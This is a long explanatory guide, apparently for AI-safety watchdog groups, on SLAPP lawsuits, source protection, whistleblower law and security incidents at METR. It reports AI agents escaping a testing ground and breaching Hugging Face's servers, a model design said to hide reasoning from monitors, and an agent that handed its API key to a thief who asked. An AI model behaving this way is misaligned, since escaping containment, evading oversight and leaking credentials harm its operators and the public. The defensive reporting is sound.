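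State anti-SLAPP laws work best in state court. Federal courts have their own rules for dismissing cases, and appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP procedures can operate alongside them. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lets judges apply much of the state's law, but it allows discovery when a motion challenges the plaintiff's evidence rather than its legal theory. In 2025 it also ended defendants' right to appeal immediately when a federal judge denies the motion. The appeals courts that cover Texas, New York and Georgia have refused to apply state early-dismissal procedures. Congress has not passed a general law that would settle the question.

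### A suit that went ahead

In November 2023, Media Matters published images showing major companies' ads on X beside pro-Nazi posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and X sued Media Matters in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but defendants can't use it in federal court there.

X could sue Media Matters without claiming that the images were forged. Wccftech's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters* quotes the complaint, in which X alleges that Media Matters built an unrepresentative feed and refreshed it until the pairings appeared, generating 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as an average user would see. Media Matters calls the suit frivolous and says X wants to bully its critics into silence. No jury has decided the case, but X's objection is serious in principle, because a real screenshot can still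 mislead readers about how often something happens.

Judge Reed O'Connor refused to pause discovery while he considered dismissing the case against Media Matters. Law & Crime reports that he saw no reason to depart from that circuit's usual practice. In August 2024 he let the case proceed. Fortune (2024) reports that he found Texas a proper place to sue because Media Matters had targeted advertisers based there, such as AT&T. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling was little indication of who was right. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) argued that Musk had in effect already won, because the cost of the suit would do the damage whatever the verdict.

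Much of the money went on arguments about where the cases should be heard. Media Matters tried to move the case to California, but O'Connor refused in May 2025, saying Media Matters had waived any contractual right to the move. An appeals court threw out that decision, and he refused again in September, according to Koenig (2025), in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*. X also sued in Ireland and Singapore. A judge in California had blocked those suits, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

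In discovery, Media Matters demanded Musk's messages and testimony. X replied that he lacked specific knowledge and was one of the busiest men on the planet, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. X also asked for the names of Media Matters' employees. In April 2026 the judge ordered the group to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, Law360), which would have given a source inside X good reason to worry.

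Media Matters laid off more than a dozen people in 2024, and Common Dreams reports that it blamed the lawsuit in part. Its own law firm demanded $4 million in unpaid fees, according to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that drew on the Times investigation. Fox News, citing the same investigation, says that some members wanted to declare bankruptcy and that the group had toned down its criticism of Musk. Darcy (2026), in *Media Matters’ Musk Mayhem*, reported another round of layoffs that June, while the legal fight continued. The Federal Trade Commission and several Republican state attorneys general also investigated Media Matters, so X did not cause all of this, and the $15 million includes the cost of dealing with those investigations.

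### A suit that reached a jury

Energy Transfer, the company behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline, first sued Greenpeace in 2017 over protests in North Dakota. A federal judge dismissed that case, which relied on racketeering law, in 2019, and the company then sued in North Dakota state court. It accused Greenpeace of helping to organize unlawful protests and of publishing falsehoods about the project. Greenpeace denied this and said the company wanted to punish it for supporting a movement led by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe.

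In March 2025 the jury awarded Energy Transfer about $667 million. Judge James Gion cut the award to $345 million that October and made it final on February 27, 2026, with 11% interest from the date of the verdict, according to News From The States. The interest comes to about $38 million a year. Greenpeace (2026) said it would seek a new trial and then, if necessary, appeal to the state's supreme court. Bravender and Farah (2026), in *Greenpeace ordered to pay pipeline giant $345M in final ruling*, expected the company to appeal as well.

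Energy Transfer denies that the suit is a SLAPP, and the verdict gives the company an argument that X never had against CCDH. American Energy Alliance's *AEA Applauds Judgment in Dakota Access Pipeline Case Against Greenpeace* (2026), a statement from an industry group, stresses that the jury found conspiracy and trespassing. Claims about conduct on the ground don't depend on anyone's opinions, and critics who only publish are unlikely to face them. But the jury also found that Greenpeace had published false statements, which any watchdog could be accused of.

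Where each case was heard explains much of the difference between the three. North Dakota has no anti-SLAPP law, so Greenpeace could not file an anti-SLAPP motion as CCDH did. X brought similar complaints about lost advertisers in California and Texas. A judge dismissed the California case after eight months, though X appealed, while the Texas case was still costing money after two and a half years. X's allegations also mattered, because it disputed the accuracy of what Media Matters had shown but tried to punish CCDH without proving anything false.

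A critic may have agreed to a court without noticing, because terms of service often say where disputes must go. Since November 2024, X's terms have sent users' lawsuits to northern Texas, KQED reports. Media Matters closed its X account rather than accept the version of the terms that took effect in January 2026. Before opening a testing account, a group should read that clause and keep a dated copy.

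### Europe's attempt

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element and requires national courts to offer early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims, along with remedies for the people sued. Directives generally need national laws to take full effect, and the deadline for those laws was May 7, 2026.

Most EU countries missed the May 7, 2026 deadline to write the Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. In *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, written for a working group of lawyers, van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) report that only six of the 26 countries concerned (Denmark has an opt-out) had laws in force: France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Italy had authorized its government to write the rules, but the government had not issued them. On July 15 the European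 Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and gave them two months to respond. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) lists all 14. The Commission can follow up with a formal opinion and eventually take a country to the EU's Court of Justice. Protection in late 2026 still depends heavily on which country's courts hear the case.

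Greenpeace International, based in Amsterdam, is testing how far the directive reaches by suing Energy Transfer in a Dutch court for damages over the American litigation. If it succeeds, a European critic could recover some of the cost of being sued in the United States, although the Netherlands is on the Commission's list.

### Insurance

Media liability insurance pays for lawyers, settlements and damages when someone sues over what a group has published, typically for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. General liability policies may cover defamation, but many exclude organizations whose business is publishing. X sued Media Matters' president and one of its reporters personally, so a policy should also name staff, volunteers and freelancers.

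Insurers commonly exclude statements the group knew were false and disputes it already expected when it applied. Many also exclude breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, claims a company may prefer to defamation. A group should ask in writing whether the insurer would defend a whole lawsuit if the policy covers only one of the claims, and whether the policy pays for answering subpoenas. Lawyers' fees often count against the policy's limit, in which case a $1 million policy would last about 40 days at Media Matters' rate of spending.

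The Midas Project tried to buy legal insurance after OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. Every insurer refused, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason, according to Field. The refusals make commercial sense, since an insurer would collect a modest premium and take on an obvious risk of a very large bill. Johnston called them "another way of constraining speech." Groups should therefore buy cover before publishing their first contentious report. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a group that lets one lapse may lose protection for everything it has already published. Groups that can't get insurance have to rely on volunteer lawyers or a shared defense fund.

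### Review before publication

Legal review lowers the chance of a suit and makes a suit easier to end. The author marks up a private copy of the draft so that every factual claim points to a saved document, recording or test log, and a lawyer reads the draft against that file. The three-person watchdog imagined earlier, which is about to accuse a lab of releasing a model too soon, might produce this:

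| Sentence in the draft | How a court would probably treat it | What the file needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The lab released the model four days before its testers finished." | Fact | A dated release notice and proof of when testing ended |
| "The lab broke its promise." | Fact, if the promise was specific | The promise as published, with any exceptions |
| "The release was reckless." | Opinion, if the report sets out the facts behind it | The evidence for those facts |
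| "The chief executive lied about the tests." | Fact, because it implies knowledge | Proof of what the executive knew at the time |

If the group has no evidence of what the executive knew, it should write that the statement was wrong and show why, rather than call it a lie. Adding "in our opinion" to the accusation does not help, because courts look at whether a sentence implies facts that someone could disprove.

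After the Media Matters case, a group that publishes an alarming answer from an AI model should say how many attempts it made, what instructions it gave the model and how often the model refused. "The model gave usable instructions in 3 of 400 attempts" is less dramatic than a screenshot but much harder to challenge.

Before publishing, the group should send the company the specific allegations, set a reasonable deadline, and print the substance of the reply. This catches errors and makes actual malice harder to prove. It also gives the company time to prepare a rebuttal or a legal threat, so the group should send questions rather than the draft, worded so they don't reveal who supplied the information. A denial alone doesn't oblige the group to drop a claim, but if the reply includes a document that contradicts the draft, publishing it unchanged would come close to actual malice.

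Staff should write internal messages knowing that an opposing lawyer may read them. A joke about "taking down" the lab could become an exhibit, and the order for Media Matters' editorial information shows how broad discovery can be. Confidential exchanges with the group's own lawyer to get legal advice are much better protected.

### When the critic sues

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a state judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings. The nonprofits also call the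 companies' conduct a public nuisance, and no court had ruled on the case by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Discovery in the suit could give the nonprofits access to the companies' internal records, but it may also expose the nonprofits' own. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from planned work to deal with the harms of AI. In California, an organization can use such a diversion to show that it has the right to sue under this law, so the companies have reason to ask for budgets, staff time records, grant applications and the emails in which managers decided to change their plans. The nonprofits can still claim associational privilege for donors and strategy, but a judge is unlikely to let them rely on their finances while withholding the records needed to check that claim.

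A watchdog that holds confidential sources should think carefully before joining such a case as a plaintiff. It can often help in other ways, such as publishing evidence for the plaintiffs to cite. If it does sue, it should tell its sources first and keep a separate record of the diverted time and money from the start, so that it can prove the diversion without disclosing its investigation notes.

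## How are sources inside AI companies identified, and how can a group protect them?

Companies seldom need to break encryption to identify an employee who talks to outsiders. They know who opened a document and who attended the meeting where it was discussed, and they can ask an employee to unlock a phone. A watchdog group controls neither the company's logs nor the employee's phone, so it protects sources mainly by limiting what it collects and publishes.

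### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, on about October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Balesni was also working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, so that people can read a model's written reasoning and check what it is doing.

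The search for a leaker reportedly began with a September 1 article in The Information about Astra, a new OpenAI model with a design said to improve performance while leaving less of the model's reasoning visible. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, security staff called three safety researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt has denied this. The staff reportedly found that chats with him used disappearing messages, which erase themselves after a set time.

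OpenAI has publicly explained the firings only in general terms. It wrote on October 9 that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, but did not connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

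Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him, in a meeting and never in writing, that the company was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. Balesni believes he lost his job for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

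Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on October 8. They deny that they were The Information's source and say the article hurt their own work, which aimed to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. Wang had permission to access the executive's mailbox for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end that access, and when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni removed sensitive details from his material before sharing it and kept his managers informed. Korbak tried to follow policies that, in the letter's words, "were being developed in real time."

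The dispute centers on that last point. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say they were unfinished. OpenAI could settle much of this, without revealing any secrets, by publishing the rules as they stood in August. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three gave Greenblatt confidential information, or that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext. Korbak's account of his dismissal rests on an unrecorded conversation, and the messages that might clear or implicate the researchers may no longer exist.

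Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The letter also shows why lawmakers care about insiders. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered Casar's earlier letter in August.

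In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher, over alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what either had allegedly leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said that before his dismissal he was asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

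Aschenbrenner and Balesni each judged for himself that what he shared was harmless. An employer may disagree, so a group that receives a "cleaned" document should not assume the source is safe just because the source is confident. The 2026 case also suggests that a leak to one outlet can expose another group's contacts, since OpenAI was apparently looking for a newspaper's source when it found a chat with a researcher.

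### What companies are afraid of

Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The engineer joined the company in 2025 (Forlini, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026). The device was reportedly behind a television in an executive meeting room (Radar Digital, *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room*, 2026). No court has ruled on these accusations.

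OpenAI found the bugging device on September 30, after the reported phone checks, and the FBI arrested the engineer on October 9. These dates don't fit some coverage, which presents the bugging as the background to the dismissals. Still, the arrest shows that the company's fear of insiders has some basis.

A leak can also damage a watchdog's own cause. If a lab finds a way to make models more capable but harder to monitor, a detailed article could help competitors copy it. A group can usually report that the lab has adopted such a technique, and what the lab's staff think of the risk, without explaining how the technique works.

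### How the list of suspects shrinks

Suppose a watchdog publishes two facts from inside a company with 5,000 employees. Eighty people opened the memo that contains the first fact, and 30 attended the meeting where someone mentioned the second. Only nine did both. If two of those nine once went to a talk by the watchdog's investigator, the company has two suspects without examining any devices. Leaving out the fact from the meeting would have kept the list at 80. Each added detail narrows a real list in the same way, and so does publishing soon after the source opened the file.

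Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, was caught largely by this method in 2017. She printed a classified report on Russian election hacking and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site, which gave the agency a copy to check that it was real. According to an FBI affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Logs showed that six people had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer with an unrelated request about a podcast. She received a prison sentence of more than five years.

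AI companies can automate the comparison of published facts with internal records. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff paste news articles into an internal version of ChatGPT with access to company documents, Slack and email. The tool reportedly finds where the published facts appear and who could see them. Nobody outside the company knows whether this has ever caught a source. Questions that employees type into AI tools can also become evidence. Radar Digital reports that investigators in the bugging case found queries about executive rooms and remote recording. An employee who asks a company chatbot about whistleblower law may leave a similar record.

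A company that suspects a leak can also mark each copy of a document differently. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had different patterns of one or two spaces between sentences. Thirteen sentence breaks allow 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, patterns, enough to give each of several thousand employees a unique copy. Other marks include invisible characters, slightly different wording, and a number that varies from copy to copy.

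Files also carry metadata. A word-processing file can hold the author's name and the time of each edit, and a photograph can hold the phone's model and location. Many color laser printers add a grid of tiny yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and the date.

Language models have made it easier to identify people from what they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, published in February 2026 by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, describes a system that matches anonymous accounts to named people or to other accounts. One model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, a search finds candidates with similar details, and a model then reasons about which candidate fits. In the best case, the system identified 68% of people with 90% of its matches correct. The best older method identified almost nobody at that accuracy.

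Those results depend mostly on what people wrote about, such as their jobs and interests, so they do not measure how well a model recognizes prose style alone. An employer has an easier task than the researchers did, since it may have only 80 suspects and thousands of work messages from each. It could still accuse the wrong person. If nine in ten matches are correct, one in ten people the system names is innocent, and a company eager to find the source may overlook that.

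### First contact

Sources are often most exposed before the group knows they exist. Someone who reads a watchdog's tip page on a work laptop may leave a record on the employer's network, and no later precaution will erase it. The page should therefore warn visitors near the top to leave and come back on a personal device their employer does not manage, using a network outside work. WIRED prints a short version of this warning under an article about OpenAI, asking current and former staff to use "a nonwork phone or computer" and to contact the reporter on Signal.

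Many employers require management software on personal phones that access work email, and depending on the setup, this may let the employer see which apps are on the phone. A source who links Signal to a work laptop also puts a copy of the conversation on that laptop.

Signal encrypts messages so that only the participants' devices can read them, and its operator keeps very little data about them. When a federal grand jury demanded records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates when an account was created and last connected. People still need a phone number to register, but since 2024 they can start a chat by username without showing the other person that number.

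None of this hides anything from someone holding the unlocked phone. They can see the contact's name, the chat and the setting for disappearing messages, and may also see message previews that the phone has stored with its notifications. Signal also can't stop the other person in the chat from taking a screenshot. Sources should turn previews off. The group's investigator should use a neutral display name, because "AI Watchdog Tips" at the top of a chat list would reveal who the source is talking to.

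SecureDrop protects a first contact better, though it takes more work. It is free software, run by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, that lets sources send files and messages to a newsroom. A source opens the newsroom's page in Tor, a browser that routes traffic through several computers so that no single one can link the visitor to the site. The page gives the source a random passphrase instead of an account. The server encrypts uploads and keeps no record of the source's internet address. Staff download the files over Tor and carry them to a computer that never goes online and holds the only key for reading them.

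SecureDrop is designed to protect a source who never wants to give a name, even to the group. It does not remove identifying details from documents or hide from an employer that someone on the office network is using Tor. It also needs dedicated servers and someone to update them and check for messages. A three-person group that expects two serious tips a year would probably do better with a well-run Signal number, and it can refer a source who needs more protection to a newspaper that runs SecureDrop. Running a drop box that nobody checks is worse than not having one, because a source may take a risk to send a warning that goes unread.

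### Why disappearing messages cut both ways

Disappearing messages are one of the few protections that still work after someone has surrendered a phone, because an employer, thief or court can't read messages that are gone. But Signal leaves a notice in the chat when someone changes the disappearing-message timer, so an investigator who finds an empty conversation with a critic of the company also finds evidence that someone set its messages to disappear.

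Disappearing messages also remove evidence that could clear a source. If Korbak and his colleagues told Greenblatt nothing confidential, the full chats would have been their best defense. An employer that finds only a disappearing-message timer can assume the worst, and it can fire someone without the level of proof a criminal court requires.

The best remedy is to make the timer routine. Signal lets users set one for all new chats, and a group can state on its website that all its conversations expire after, say, one week. The setting then reveals little about any one source. This works less well for an employee who uses the timer only with outsiders, or whose employer requires staff to keep work-related messages. Large AI companies face many lawsuits, and an employee may be under a litigation hold. A source should ask a lawyer about this before turning a timer on.

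Once an employer or investigator has asked for a source's messages, the group must not suggest deleting them. That advice could implicate the group in destroying evidence, even if the conversation itself was lawful.

A group should discuss phone inspections with a source in their first or second conversation. A company can generally inspect a phone it owns. For personal phones, California law restricts employers from demanding access to private accounts and messages, but makes an exception for material reasonably believed to be relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee can still refuse, but because of the exception, the law may not protect them from being fired for it.

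Before an inspection happens, the source and the group can agree on what each of them will do:

- The source asks for the request in writing and for time to speak to a lawyer, whose number is already on paper somewhere outside the phone.
- The source does not lie. A false answer gives the employer a reason for dismissal that has nothing to do with safety, and lying to a federal agent is a crime.
- The source does not wipe the phone or open the chat "just to show there's nothing in it," since an inspector could then scroll through the others.
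- The group stops writing to the source, and if the company asks, it refuses to confirm or deny that it knows anyone there. It gives the same reply about people it has never heard of, or else the refusal would itself be an answer.

### From document to publication

When a document arrives, the investigator should open it on an offline computer. Dangerzone, a free tool from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, turns a file into images and builds a new PDF from them, which removes hidden code and most metadata. The new PDF will still show everything visible on the page, including spacing altered to identify the recipient and a faint watermark with the viewer's name.

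Retyping the text removes the spacing and invisible characters but keeps any altered wording, so the group should also paraphrase. It should round figures too, since one copy of a slide might give 37 failures in 412 test runs, another 38 and a third 39. A report that says "about 9%" is accurate for all three. The exact figure stays in the private evidence file that the group's lawyer checks before publication.

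Leaving out an image of the original page makes a report less vivid and persuasive and gives the company more room to deny it, but publishing the image would give the company its best clue to the source. The group can regain some credibility by confirming the same fact another way, such as through a public filing, a test it can run itself or another employee who knows it independently. This also widens the company's list of suspects.

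Staff should do the paraphrasing themselves, without an online AI service. Pasting a leaked memo into a chatbot puts it on another company's server, possibly one run by the lab the group is investigating. The same caution applies to using the source's own phrases in emails, drafts and requests for comment. The Intercept made the mistake of showing its evidence to the people hunting for its source.

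Only one person in the group should know the source's name. This is an example of compartmentalization, which means limiting each piece of information to the people, devices and accounts that need it. Colleagues can use a code name, and the person who knows the real name should keep it out of contact lists, calendars and expense claims. Even if all messages are encrypted, a lunch near the lab's office charged to the group's credit card could help identify the source.

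### Telling the source the risks

A group should honestly tell a source about the risks before the source hands anything over, while the source can still decide not to. Investigators have an interest in playing the risks down, so it helps if a colleague with no stake in the story reads the source a prepared warning.

The page should warn that the company may identify the source even if the group does everything right, and can dismiss them without giving a written reason. It should add that losing the job may mean losing unvested shares, health insurance and, for a worker on an H-1B visa, the right to stay in the United States after about 60 days. It should also state clearly whether the group can pay for a lawyer. Most small groups can't, and a promise of "full support" could badly mislead a source.

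The group should also tell the source what it will do if it receives a subpoena. A small group can promise to object and ask a court to protect the source's name. It should not promise never to reveal the name unless the staff member who might be jailed for contempt has agreed. The group and the source should also agree on what the source may withdraw and until when. Letting a source withdraw just before publication may mean losing the report, but the source usually has more to lose.

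### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report to a government office or a manager, but give much weaker protection to those who talk to a private group.

| Law | Status | Which reports it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports by staff responsible for critical safety risks to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who can act on them |
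| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None of its own; the state's general labor law protects reports to a supervisor or public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Reports inside the company or to an authority, and public disclosure under certain conditions |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill that Congress has not enacted | Would protect reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor |

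SB 53 protects employees who report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

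SB 53 probably would not have protected the OpenAI researchers, even on their own account. Their work may well have put them in the group of employees the law covers, but neither METR nor an outside researcher like Greenblatt is on the list of people to whom a covered employee may report. The three also describe their conversations as ordinary work, not as reports of danger or lawbreaking. Employees saw this gap two years earlier, in June 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent expert organization. A watchdog or evaluator would be such an organization.

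European rules go further. An employee who has reported to an authority and seen no proper action, normally within three months, can go public and keep the law's protection. So can someone with reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, or retaliation if they report to the authority. Under the directive's preamble, telling a civil society organization is one way of going public. An employee who meets these conditions can also lawfully disclose a trade secret if that was necessary to reveal the breach. These rules might help someone in a company's Paris or Dublin office get a job back, but they would be of little use to a colleague in San Francisco.

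The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would cover contractors as well as employees and let them take complaints to the Department of Labor and then to federal court. It would extend protection well beyond California, but it would not cover talking to a watchdog.

In the United States, a source is better off seeing a lawyer before talking to a watchdog, because the federal exception for trade secrets covers disclosures to lawyers but not to watchdogs. The lawyer can take the matter to the attorney general, and the employee can then decide how much, if anything, to tell a group in public. For many insiders, the most useful thing a group can offer is a lawyer's phone number, before it has heard any specifics. Confidentiality agreements generally do not stop anyone from reporting a crime to the government, but companies have sometimes written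 them as though they did, and frightened employees tend to believe what they signed.

### What not to ask for, and what not to keep

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call because the subject was of public concern and he had played no part in the recording. A group keeps that protection by taking no part in obtaining information. It can ask "What worries you?" and "Who else would know?", but it should not ask an employee to copy a file, open a restricted folder, use a colleague's login or record a meeting. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, and after the bugging case a company would probably call the FBI.

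A watchdog should not accept model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), source code, passwords, customers' chats, or details of security holes the company hasn't fixed, even if a source volunteers them. This material is worth a great deal to a rival lab or a hostile government, and it proves almost nothing that a watchdog needs to prove. If such a file arrives uninvited, the investigator should not open, copy or forward it, and should call a lawyer the same day. Deleting it before getting legal advice could destroy evidence, and keeping it would make a small office a target for much better-equipped thieves.

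The group should also refuse information about the source that it doesn't need. It rarely needs a job title more exact than "a current employee who worked on testing," and it doesn't need to keep a copy of a staff badge after checking it. It can delete early messages that led nowhere at the next date on the retention schedule, unless a litigation hold applies. If it keeps them, an investigator who talks to twenty employees over a year and uses information from two will still have the names of eighteen people who decided not to take the risk.

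## How are small organizations hacked and watched, and which defenses work?

In March 2026 someone stole an API key from METR through a researcher's side project. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a company's models on the key holder's account. The key was on a server that the researcher had rented from Amazon through a personal account to run AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login but had let an AI write the app, and a flaw in the code turned the login off without warning. For several days anyone on the internet could get in.

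METR suspects that the thief searched public lists of new websites for names that suggested AI. The thief asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent gave it. The key had no spending limit, and over the next three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. The developer had given METR the credits free, so METR lost no money, but there was also no bill that might have alerted anyone. METR's staff run very large tests and were used to heavy traffic and spurious error messages, and their usage dashboard hid some of the evidence.

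Once staff realized that the surge did not come from any test, they traced it to the researcher's server. They cut off all the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk, replaced every credential on it, and copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop. They also told the AI company whose credits the thief had used. Calif, METR's security contractor, checked the staff's findings and looked for a wider break-in. Neither Calif nor the staff found any loss beyond the one key. Copying a machine has to come before wiping it, because wiping destroys the evidence of what the thief did.

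METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on machines it does not control. Researchers now need a security review before they put an app online, and METR has added spending alerts to keys where it can. Spread evenly over three weeks, $600,000 is about $29,000 a day, so an alert at $1,000 a day on that key would have gone off within the first hour. METR's internal barriers limited the damage more than anything it did afterward, because they kept the researcher from having access to confidential material.

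### What AI groups have faced so far

METR's second incident was a deliberate campaign. In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to unreleased models. The attackers used AI agents to look for flaws. They tried passwords stolen elsewhere, scanned new services as METR put them online, and sent phishing messages to staff. While it investigated, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off staff access to sensitive data.

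A few days later, METR put one of those services back up without noticing that it had a bug. The service let visitors query a database of test results, and the bug could have exposed unpublished results, including some confidential material that had ended up there by mistake. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had briefly tried the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public pages to separate systems.

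Watchdogs have also faced deception. The "Michael Chen" who wrote to Encode belonged to a site that had published 94 articles since late December, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. The site's public code included a system for automatically contacting people and collecting their quotes, so each additional fake interview would have cost its operators almost nothing.

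Corporate intelligence firms also watch critics of AI, mostly by reading what they post. Boguslaw (2026) obtained documents showing that the firm RANE offered a US energy regulator a report on hostility to the technology sector. Kroll sells data center operators intelligence on activism, and Liferaft published an analysis of thousands of posts about AI companies and executives. The firms present this as protection against threats, which is a legitimate service, but their categories also include peaceful protest. Boguslaw reports no hacking. A watchdog should assume such firms read its public posts and event pages, and should keep travel plans and meeting places off both.

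Nobody has produced public evidence that an AI company hacked one of its critics. The closest precedent in the industry is from 2024, when a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people connected to one leading US AI organization, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The cases that follow involve journalists, human-rights workers and climate campaigners, who use the same phones and email services as AI watchdogs and hold similar secrets.

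### Phishing with and without a password

*Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes two phishing campaigns against journalists and exiled activists, and concludes with high confidence that the attackers ran them at the Chinese government's request. The researchers work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates digital attacks on civil society. They examined suspicious messages that targets shared and traced the web addresses behind them. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, itself a target, puts the total at more than 100 web domains aimed at at least a dozen people. These are only the cases the researchers could see, so they don't show how often journalists and activists are attacked.

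One campaign relied on fake login pages. Some versions of the page immediately pass the victim's password and the six-digit code from their phone to the real site. The site then returns a session token, a string that keeps the user logged in, and the attacker can capture it.

In the other campaign, victims went through the normal Google or Microsoft sign-in process and approved an app that the attackers controlled. This created an OAuth token, which lets an app read someone's email or files without knowing the password. Two-factor login doesn't stop this attack, and changing the password afterward doesn't end it. The victim has to remove the app's access in the account's settings.

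The attackers put more effort into their stories than into their software. In June 2025, a supposed whistleblower who said he was a former Beijing court assistant offered an ICIJ reporter secret files about a $10 million embezzlement. The name on his email account belonged to a former US diplomat. The reporter exchanged more than a dozen emails with him but never clicked his link, and the supposed whistleblower complained about the time he had spent. A watchdog with a tip line is an easy target for this approach because its work includes reading files from strangers.

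Impostors also posed as ICIJ reporters in messages to people ICIJ might talk to, and offered at least two people in Taiwan new phones, which never arrived. A group should therefore publish its real contact addresses and ask people to report anyone else who uses its name. China's embassy in Washington told ICIJ that China opposes all cyberattacks. In July 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged executives whom they accuse of helping the campaign, according to ICIJ (2026).

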